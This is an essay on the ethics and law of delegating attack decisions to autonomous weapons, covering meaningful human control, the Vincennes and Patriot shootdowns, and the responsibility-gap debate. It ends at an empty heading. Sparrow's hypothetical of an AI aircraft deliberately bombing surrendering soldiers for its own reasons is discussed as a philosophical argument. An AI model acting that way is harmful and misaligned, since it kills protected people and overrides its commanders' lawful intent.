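# Human control over targeting: the ethics of delegating attack decisions to machines

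## What is delegated to a targeting machine, and why it is a moral question

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Crude versions have existed for over a century. In 1907 states agreed limits on sea mines that explode on contact, with nobody needed to fire them. Newer weapons can react to far more than contact, and software now does much of the targeting work even when a person gives the order to attack. Governments have discussed the subject at UN meetings since 2014. Many of them, along with the Red Cross and several campaign groups, hold that a human must control decisions to attack. Defenders of greater autonomy reply that a well-built machine might kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers do. The dispute involves law and engineering, but also a moral question: how much of a decision to kill can a person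 hand over and still count as the one who made it?

### The steps of an attack

An attack involves a chain of decisions, and a machine can take over some of them while people keep the rest. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means locating and identifying the object. "Target" covers both choosing it and approving the attack, but the table below lists these as separate decisions.

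| Step | What has to happen | What a machine can do in a person's place |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone notices an object or person that might be a target | Scan radar, video or other data and flag candidates |
| Identify (fix, track) | Staff establish what it is and where it is, and keep watch on it | Classify it by shape, heat, speed or radio signal, and follow it |
| Select (target) | Staff compare it with the commander's priorities and choose a weapon | Rank the candidates and match them with weapons |
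| Approve (target) | Staff check the law and estimate civilian harm; a person with authority says yes or no | Calculate the estimate, or remove the need for a separate yes to this target |
| Engage | The order goes out and the weapon fires | Fire when the sensor data match |
| Assess | Someone looks at the damage and considers a second strike | Compare images and recommend another attack |

Most of the checks happen in the approval step. Staff confirm that the target fits the commander's guidance and that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that this can take a long time. They also describe a faster process, in which an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find, identify and attack a target almost in one go, with a much shorter approval. This process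 doesn't require artificial intelligence. Wherever targets are fleeting, forces are already under pressure to shorten the approval step, and software can shorten it further.

### Remote control, decision support and autonomy

People often confuse three arrangements. In the first, remote control, a person watches the target through a camera, chooses it and fires. A drone pilot may sit a continent away and can still make every judgement involved in the attack.

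A decision support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person, who then decides whether to attack. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, argue that such systems still carry grave risks of their own, and they call on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until international rules exist. They worry that the law of war depends on "moments of morally engaged human decision-making", and that a list of ready-made targets can take the moral engagement out of those moments while leaving the formal approval step in place.

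Autonomous weapons are the only weapons that attack without a person approving each target separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to uphold the law of war, defines them this way. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked. It includes mines, as well as some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find something to hit) and the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from missiles, at least in certain modes. Governments at the UN talks in Geneva have proposed their own definitions.

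A target profile takes the place of the missing approval. It is a generalised description that triggers the weapon's attack when sensor data match it. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper Richard Moyes wrote for the British non-profit Article 36, contrasts this with ordinary artillery. A gunner applies force to a "where and when" because she believes the enemy is at that spot now, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what" and leaves the where and when to the sensors.

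Landmines show how loosely a weapon's target profile can match what its user intends to hit. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than about 10 kilograms. Its makers intend it for soldiers, but a schoolchild or a goat also fits the profile. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a narrower profile but still cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. More elaborate sensors can make the match closer, but a very strict profile will miss real targets whose heat or shape differs slightly from it. A weapon with a crude profile needs tight limits on where it operates. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that homes in on engine heat. A commander may intend it for armoured vehicles, but on a road with mixed traffic, civilian cars also fit the profile.

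This is why the user may not know what the weapon will hit. When she activates it, she knows the target profile, the area and how long the weapon will search, but the object that eventually matches the profile may not have arrived yet. According to the ICRC, users do not choose, and likely will not know, which person or object will set off a strike, or precisely when and where. In a later position paper (2026), the ICRC makes the stronger claim that the user cannot determine these things in advance. How much this matters depends on the weapon and where it is used. A ship's gun that switches on for a few minutes in empty sea, against objects moving at the speed of a missile, is unlikely to hit something its user did not expect. The risk is much greater with a drone that searches a town for hours. The ICRC reports that armed forces currently use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars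 and warships, usually away from civilians and nearly always with a human supervisor, but that military investment is moving towards a wider range of targets and situations.

The ICRC also insists that a human always makes the decision to launch. Even so, that person delegates the judgement about each individual target. They decide that the weapon may attack whatever fits the target profile, but nobody then decides that it should attack a particular truck.

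### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers, officials and campaigners usually describe the human role in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each attack, on the loop if a person can supervise the weapon and stop it, and out of the loop if no person is involved after activation. Human Rights Watch and IHRC (2013), the latter a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, helped popularise these terms. They classed some weapons with a human technically on the loop as fully autonomous because they considered very limited supervision equivalent to none.

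The image of a human "in the loop" is flawed because whether someone is in the loop depends on which steps it includes. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, gives the example of a pilot who uses the aircraft's radar to establish that an object is hostile, then releases an ordinary air-to-air missile. The missile flies to a set volume of sky, turns on its own radar, detects the object and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the launch but not if it covers only the final approach, even though the missile works the same way in both descriptions.

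The second and more serious complaint in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) is that the "loop" vocabulary sets no standard for what the human does. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should therefore drop it altogether. Someone who presses "fire" each time a light comes on is as much in the loop as someone who understands the situation and can change the outcome. One of his cases is the Army's C-RAM, a gun that detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and then fires hundreds of shells at them. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time to do so that some critics classify the operator as out of the loop.

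DiNapoli prefers the standard of meaningful human control, which requires enough control, of the right kind, to make an attack the act of a responsible person. Accounts differ on what that involves. He cites a demanding list from Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against these weapons: the human must have training, adequate information and enough time to deliberate, and must answer for the decision. The loop terms are still useful for describing where a person stands, but they don't show whether that person is deciding anything.

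### Three rules of attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs attacks through the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these rules. They are also customary law in both civil wars and wars between states, according to an ICRC guide (2017).

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A warship is fairly easy to classify, but the status of many other objects and people depends on the circumstances. A civilian truck becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers to the front and stops being one afterwards. A civilian who steals rifles from a base is taking a direct part in the fighting if the rifles are for the enemy, but remains protected if the motive is private profit. A combatant who surrenders or lies wounded becomes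 protected within seconds. The ICRC notes that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may produce similar sensor readings. When a person's status is in doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that the person is a civilian.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. No formula converts one into the other. Destroying a radar may bring a large advantage on the eve of an air raid and very little a day later, though the radar looks the same to any sensor.

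The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to give warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty continues after the order is given, so advance instructions alone cannot fulfil it.

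All three rules use words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which a person has to apply to the situation. The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law works only through human decisions. The Protocol expressly addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A person who launches a machine can break these rules, but the machine itself can't, any more than a rifle can.

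If a person has to make the judgement, and no one intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, the user must judge every possible strike in advance. The ICRC accepts this. It treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, and concludes that a user can meet the duty only under strict limits on area, duration and type of target. It would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, because it finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which a weapon using a target profile could detect all the signs that a person is protected.

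The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what limits the existing rules contain, and some lawyers deny that current law requires human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. The text of the Protocol seems to support the ICRC's view of who holds the duties, but it is much less clear about how specific that person's judgement must be, or how close to the strike they must make it.

### The Martens Clause

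The Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague conference of 1899, holds that in cases no treaty covers, people remain under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) explains that the clause is meant to prevent the inference that whatever no treaty forbids is allowed.

The clause's legal force is disputed. In a 2017 post on an ICRC blog, the philosopher Robert Sparrow distinguishes a narrow reading from a broad one. Under the narrow reading, which powerful states have tended to prefer, the clause merely reaffirms customary law. Under the broad reading, humanity and public conscience can themselves be grounds for a prohibition. Under a moderate reading, the clause only guides the interpretation of other rules.

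The broad reading needs a way to find out what the public conscience dictates. Opinion polls mostly show unease about autonomous weapons, but Sparrow doubts that they are adequate evidence, because nobody has a reliable method for polling the whole world, answers shift with the wording, and few respondents know much about the weapons. Consulting experts has its own problem, since they often come from the countries that are building the weapons. Sparrow proposes relying instead on the conclusions of open and inclusive public deliberation. That is more attractive than polling, but a court or government would have to guess when the deliberation had finished and what it had concluded. The clause gives moral argument a recognised place in the law of weapons, but any conclusion about autonomous weapons still depends on how good the arguments are.

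### What makes a person responsible

Those arguments rely on ordinary ideas about responsibility. Aristotle excused people for what they did under compulsion or through ignorance, and most later accounts also require some form of control and knowledge. A person is responsible for an outcome if she knew or should have known what she was doing, if she had control, meaning that she could have changed the outcome by acting otherwise, and if the outcome bears the right relation to her intention. She can be to blame for an outcome she did not want if she knowingly accepted it or carelessly risked it. The ICRC applies the same idea to weapons when it asks for a sufficiently direct and close connection between what the user intends and what the weapon eventually does. Some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine kills wrongly and nobody meets these conditions.

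Suppose an air defence operator, Dana, is guarding an airfield. Her launcher cannot fire unless she presses a button, so she is in the loop. One night the software labels an approaching object a cruise missile, and Dana has twelve seconds to decide whether to fire. Her screen shows the object's speed, height and label. It doesn't show how the software arrived at the label, or that an air ambulance is running late and off its usual route. She presses the button and kills the ambulance's crew and a patient.

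Nobody forced her to fire, and a log of the night would record a human decision. But she did not know what she was shooting at and could not have found out in time. Neither more time nor better information would have been enough alone. She would have learned no more from the same screen in ten minutes than she did in twelve seconds, and she would not have found the ambulance's flight plan in time if it had been on page four of a menu.

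Now suppose Dana has both a clear display and two full minutes, and the software has been right four hundred times in a row. She presses the button without looking at the flight plan. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Here she could have known, so some blame seems fair, though how much is harder to say. Her trust was reasonable on most nights, and other people chose the software, wrote the training course and decided how many alarms one operator should handle in a shift. Responsibility for this kind of failure can be shared between the operator and the people who arranged her work.

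### Results and process

The debate involves two families of argument, which differ most clearly when the weapons work as intended. Arguments from results concern how many people are wrongly killed. The ICRC describes the main ethical case for autonomous weapons as the possibility that greater precision and reliability might improve respect for the law and reduce humanitarian harm. A supporting argument is that armed forces have a duty to protect their own soldiers.

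Suppose that human crews attack the wrong target in 20 of every 1,000 strikes and a machine does so in 10. The machine appears to spare ten targets, and anyone who keeps the crews on principle owes the people in those targets an explanation. But the comparison also depends on how many strikes are launched. If the machine makes attacking so easy that its owner launches 3,000 strikes instead of 1,000, the number of wrongful strikes rises from 20 to 30 even though the error rate has halved. Arguments from results can also count directly against autonomy, for instance if an enemy learns to deceive the sensors or if two opposing systems interact in ways nobody foresaw. Such arguments favour whichever arrangement does better in the field, and for many new weapons the field data are thin or secret.

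Arguments from process concern who decides and how. They include the claims that a human intention must stand behind each use of lethal force, that someone must be answerable for it, and that letting a machine select who dies violates human dignity. As the ICRC observes, these objections do not depend on how sophisticated the technology is, so they would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

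The obvious objection to valuing process is that deliberation does nothing for a civilian who is killed anyway. People in wars also deliberate badly, out of fear or revenge. Defenders of process can answer that a person who decides is able to refuse, and that others can demand her reasons afterwards. This answer holds up only if she could really have refused and had reasons. It is weak in Dana's case on the first night, when she had only a coloured label and twelve seconds. Anyone who objects on grounds of process to replacing her with an automatic trigger has to explain what she contributed by pressing the button, and the objection may also condemn the way she was already working.

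## Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns: two air defence failures

Air defence crews have made fatal mistakes, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of them almost second by second. In July 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although data in the ship's computers contradicted what they believed about the plane. In the 2003 Iraq war the error began in the software of American Patriot missile batteries, which labelled friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. The crews had the power to hold fire, but three people aboard the aircraft were killed.

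### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the Iran-Iraq War. It carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles and can track many objects at once. On the morning of 3 July the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner's route led towards the ship.

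Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the memories of the ship's crew with the ship's data tapes. The two accounts began to differ within minutes of the airliner's take-off.

| Time (GMT) | Aegis data on the airliner | What the crew believed and did |
|---|---|---|
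| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, sending a code that civilian aircraft use | An operator labels it unknown and presumably hostile |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, climbing past 6,000 feet | Another operator reports a military code, and the label becomes F-14, a fighter that Iran flew |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers tells his superiors he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away |
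| 06:52 | 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire but orders the missile-guidance radar onto the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 14 miles away at 12,000 feet, still climbing | Operators report that it is descending, and Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 miles away at nearly 13,000 feet | Two missiles leave the ship and hit the airliner about 8 miles out |

The F-14 label came from a misleading signal. Aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The operator who reported the military code had seen it on a separate indicator, which queried one patch of sky until he moved it by hand. He had left it pointing at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty's team thought the signal most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground there and reached the ship because of unusual atmospheric conditions.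 Aegis itself never attached the military code to the airliner.

From then on, the crew's expectations largely shaped how they interpreted what they saw. They knew that Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. Much of what they noticed was as consistent with an airliner as with an attacking fighter. The aircraft ignored repeated warnings, but its pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the calls didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. One call, on the military frequency, was to an "Iranian F-14". The aircraft was also three miles off the centre of its air corridor, which was 20 miles wide but appeared on the ship's screen as a single line. One officer jumped up and said that this might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show he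 had heard, but the crew did not change the aircraft's label.

Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile, so it might have raised a doubt. The tapes show a steady climb from take-off to impact. Yet 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the operator who relayed reports on air traffic began announcing that the aircraft was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person under stress who feels sure of what is happening may unconsciously distort new information to fit. They made this diagnosis after the event, and Fogarty left other explanations open. The operator may have read out the range, which was falling, and his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude.

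*Meaning-less Human Control*, by the international relations scholars Bode and Watts (2021), points instead to a change of track number inside Aegis. The system had automatically given the airliner a new number, and the old one now belonged to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier. Anyone who called up the old number would have seen the jet's figures. Fogarty's timeline shows one operator doing so for five seconds, but he was not the man who made the reports. The crew's memories are of little help. Several recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell into the sea.

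The displays made it easy to miss that the report was false, whatever had caused it. Rogers and his senior officers faced four large screens that plotted ships and aircraft but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only on a small read-out at each console. Rogers did not normally use his, because he thought his operators were better at reading it, and he kept his large screen focused on the gunboats. He also practised "command by negation", under which subordinates carry on unless the captain objects. The officer who advised him on air threats had the correct altitude in front of him but passed on the shouted reports without looking at it. He later explained that he had worked with the people making the reports and had no reason to doubt them.

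Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and forty seconds when he decided to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. In the preceding minutes, one of the ship's guns had fouled, and the ship had heeled over in a hard turn at 30 knots so that the other gun could keep firing.

The US Department of Defense cleared everyone involved. Fogarty found no negligence and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. Crist sent the air-threat adviser a mild letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on the advice of Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe held Iran chiefly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. He also doubted that the false reports had changed the outcome, because an unidentified aircraft that kept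 approaching and did not answer would have seemed a threat anyway. Crist thought the last altitude report may have been pivotal. Crowe's view is hardly reassuring, because it implies that the crew would probably have fired even without their worst mistakes.

The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged the aircraft harmless. His ship had no Aegis of its own but received the same tactical data as the Vincennes. Bode and Watts treat this as evidence that a correct reading was possible. It was, but he had less reason to fear an attack, because the airliner was flying almost straight at the Vincennes and was due to pass the Sides at a distance.

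Defenders of greater autonomy can find some support in this case. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. But Aegis could only measure the aircraft's height and speed, not identify its type. An automatic weapon programmed to attack any aircraft that approached from Bandar Abbas and ignored warnings would have killed the same passengers. The case shows that human decision-makers can judge badly even when accurate data is available, but it doesn't show that a machine would have done better.

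### The Patriot batteries

Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down both missiles and aircraft. The United States and its allies sent about 60 Patriot units to the 2003 Iraq war. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, their task was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

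Late on 22 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the pilot had just begun his descent when a Patriot battery detected the aircraft. The Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which appeared to be coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

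The British board of inquiry found many contributory causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and had limited information about friendly aircraft nearby. They had not loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that could have identified the Tornado. The battery's equipment for the other mode was working, but the aircraft's had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

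The crew checked the machine's label by sending an IFF query and received no reply. This check added little because the software already treated silence as one sign of a missile, so the crew were largely confirming the label with evidence that had helped to produce it. An independent check would have needed another source, such as a list of returning flights or a call to someone with a wider view of the sky.

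Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* discusses the death of Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot killed by another Patriot missile in April. The software had misidentified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* also describes a third incident, in which a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed a Patriot radar in response. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its public summary doesn't explain what the Patriot crew that shot White down saw or did, so the Tornado shootdown is much better documented.

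The Defense Science Board nevertheless identified weaknesses that went beyond one battery. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software, which would have made sense under a heavy missile attack. But the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

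The British board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the aircraft's crew would probably have lived if the Patriot battery had waited. The Patriot crew could hold fire, but only by waiting while an apparent missile flew at them. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats and given little attention to false alarms, and nothing on the display gave them a reason to hesitate. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news story, reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence. That may be fair to the crew, but it means that people can follow every procedure and still exercise very little control, because they have no grounds for using their veto and no time to find any.

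The officers on the Vincennes should have relied more on their computers, and the Patriot crew should have relied less on theirs. An instruction to trust the machine, or to distrust it, would have prevented one accident and made the other more likely. Both crews lacked a way to tell whether to trust the machine. A later section describes experiments that test how often people checking a machine's advice to kill notice that the advice is wrong.

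### Moral crumple zones

Official reviewers cleared the crews in both cases. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is concerned about the opposite outcome, in which a human operator takes the blame for an accident over which she had only limited control. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and, often, of the people who designed or managed it.

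Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the automatic controls handed much of the flying back to the pilots. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They responded wrongly to a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects to certification rules that treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Those rules do not cover a failure in the handover, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail.

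She finds a similar pattern in the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed the operators, although the control room had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank. But she doesn't think every accident with a complex machine creates a moral crumple zone. When a computerised radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public learned of them only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. She thinks operators are most exposed to blame right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has looked closely at the design.

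The Vincennes case only partly fits Elish's pattern of faultless technology and faulty humans. Crowe declared that Aegis had performed as designed and attributed the crew's errors to the pressures of combat, but he also called for better displays and excused the crew. The British inquiry likewise attributed the Tornado's loss to a mix of software, training, equipment and planning. In these cases, the danger that no one in the armed forces responsible would take any blame for 293 deaths was greater than the danger that an operator would take too much. Limited control still does not excuse everyone, since the adviser on the Vincennes could have found the correct altitude with one glance.

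The shootdown of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020 matches Elish's description more closely. An Iranian air defence unit destroyed the aircraft near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian officials blamed human error, and Bode and Watts recount that a senior commander said any mistake had been made by "one of our members". The Tor-M1 system that fired can reportedly go from identifying a target to launching a missile in eight seconds, so blaming an individual operator leaves open whether anyone could have done the job properly.

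### Has air defence lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts think that failures like these belong to a longer trend. They catalogued 28 air defence systems from around the world and found that successive upgrades had given machines more and more of the targeting work. Operators had moved from actively controlling the weapon to supervising it. They describe the resulting job as both minimal and impossibly complex, because the operator has little to do for long periods and then has to judge a machine's output within seconds. Several of the short-range systems they studied have reported reaction times of around six seconds.

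Bode and Watts also make a larger argument, that decades of using air defence systems have quietly created a norm, or shared understanding of what is appropriate, that accepts a reduced human role. At least 89 countries' armed forces use these systems, and most people in the debate on autonomous weapons have regarded them as unproblematic. No government announced or publicly defended this norm. Diplomats may therefore agree on a demanding rule about human control while their armed forces continue to follow a much weaker one.

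As a remedy, they propose three conditions for meaningful control over a specific attack. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around the weapon, and be able to scrutinise the machine's output instead of over-trusting it. She must also be able to abort the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they fell short on the other conditions. Their training had neglected false alarms, their communications were incomplete, and they had a minute to question a label they had learned to trust.

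The evidence that the operator's job has changed is fairly strong, although it relies on public sources, including manufacturers' descriptions of their own products. It is harder to show that common practice has become a norm. Governments may accept a six-second reaction time for a gun that protects a ship from missiles without accepting it for a drone that hunts vehicles in a town. Some institutions also tried to strengthen the operator's role after these accidents. The US Navy spent seven years on research after the Vincennes disaster and changed the Aegis displays, and the Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot. Bode and Watts reply that such changes were tactical, and that nobody used them to ask whether adding ever more automation was appropriate. Their argument is most persuasive as a warning against citing existing air defences as proof that humans are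 safely in control.

### The duty to protect

The strongest argument for these systems is that people are too slow to intercept missiles without them. John Hawley, a Patriot expert whom Bode and Watts cite, considers intercepting a ballistic missile too complex and too fast for a human to take part directly. In 2003 Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused any damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board called this a substantial success in the same report that criticised the shootdowns. Critics who count only the three airmen killed in the shootdowns leave out the people those missiles might have killed.

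This argument rests on a moral duty as well as a military interest, because commanders who send people into danger owe them protection. Fourteen months before the Vincennes fired, the crew of the frigate USS Stark observed an Iraqi jet for about an hour, and the captain chose not to engage it. The jet hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rogers knew all this. A captain who waits for certainty risks the lives of a crew who cannot leave the ship, and he may have no chance to correct the mistake.

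But the need for speed justifies automation only against threats too fast for people, and only if the system can distinguish them from everything else in the sky. Flight 655 was an airliner flying at about 380 knots, and the Vincennes tracked it for seven minutes. The duty to protect one's own forces also applied to White and the crew of the Tornado, who were killed by batteries on their own side. Several of the failings the British board identified could have been fixed without slowing the response to a real missile. Planners could have written a narrower description of the threat, given the battery the missing IFF codes and routed returning aircraft with the batteries' positions in mind.

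## Sparrow's argument about responsibility for a machine's killing

The reviewers who cleared the air defence crews could still point to human choices behind each disaster, such as an adviser's failure to check an altitude and the planners' overly broad description of a missile. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a more autonomous weapon could commit what would normally be a war crime, with no one we could fairly hold responsible. He concludes that using such a weapon in war is wrong. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller reject this conclusion but call the argument the most important one against killer robots.

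### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, had named the underlying problem three years earlier. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from how people usually divide responsibility for a machine. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, which gives her control over it. If it works as described, she is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is.

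Machines that learn don't fit this scheme, because nobody can write a complete manual for them. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but could not have predicted this wait. Some systems learn by trial and error in use, so mistakes are part of how they improve. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, whereas Sparrow thinks that armies should not use the ones that kill.

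### The surrendering soldiers

Sparrow imagines an aircraft that runs on advanced artificial intelligence and deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers. They have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. There is no targeting error and no confusion in the aircraft's orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument that nobody can take the pilot's place runs as follows:

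1. Fighting a war justly requires that we can fairly hold someone responsible for each death in it.
2. We cannot fairly hold the programmers responsible for a choice that they could neither predict nor control.
3. We cannot fairly hold the commander responsible, because her orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because nothing we did to it would count as punishment.
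5. There is no other candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use the weapon in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise mainly on respect. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that without this we treat them like vermin. He also thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the killing and the reasons for it. He makes the practical point that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify a responsible person. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties.

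On the second premise, Sparrow argues that programmers who warn the buyer about a flaw pass responsibility to whoever deploys the weapon anyway. If the machine also learns from experience, blaming the programmers for its choices is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He thinks that docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot could suffer in a way that might move us to sympathy. But a robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of a human soldier would bring no moral gain.

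The argument applies to fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests. Sparrow accepts that a commander who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and he takes the same view of the autonomous weapons of 2007. A weapon that matches sensor data to a fixed target profile seems much closer to artillery than to his imaginary aircraft. He also accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to abandon that requirement because of faster combat and vulnerable radio links.

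### Deaths that are nobody's fault

Simpson and Müller dispute the first premise by comparing weapons with bridges. If a driver takes a 7-ton truck over a bridge with a 5-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But suppose the bridge collapses in a flood that comes only once in 300 years. Nobody is to blame for the deaths, because the money needed to make the bridge survive such a flood could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level.

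Public authorities would decide how reliably a weapon must spare civilians. Engineers would have to build it to that standard, and commanders would have to use it within the limits. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If they all did their jobs and the weapon still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller think using it could still be permissible, provided that the enemy's civilians face less risk of an unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and that this risk is as low as the technology allows.

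Those civilians never agreed to face robots, and the army that sends them removes the danger only from its own soldiers. Simpson and Müller use invented numbers to explain why this need not be unfair. Suppose that 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but the million can fairly object that others are safer at their expense. A different policy removes the risk for half the population and cuts it to 1 in a million for the other half. Expected deaths fall to 10 and everyone is safer, though not equally. Using good robots would resemble the second policy. The comparison must also count any extra attacks that the robots make easier to launch.

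Sparrow's best reply is that his aircraft, unlike a failing bridge, bombed the soldiers for reasons, and telling their relatives that the overall risk had fallen doesn't explain why they died. Simpson and Müller limit their claim about blameless malfunctions to machines with goals fixed by their programmers. The comparison with a bridge seems sound for those machines, but only if someone has set a standard and tested the weapon against it. Where governments have not done so, Simpson and Müller would blame the governments. This is also a problem for the fifth premise, because Sparrow considers the programmer, the commander and the machine, but not the officials who allowed the weapon into service.

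### What a commander controls

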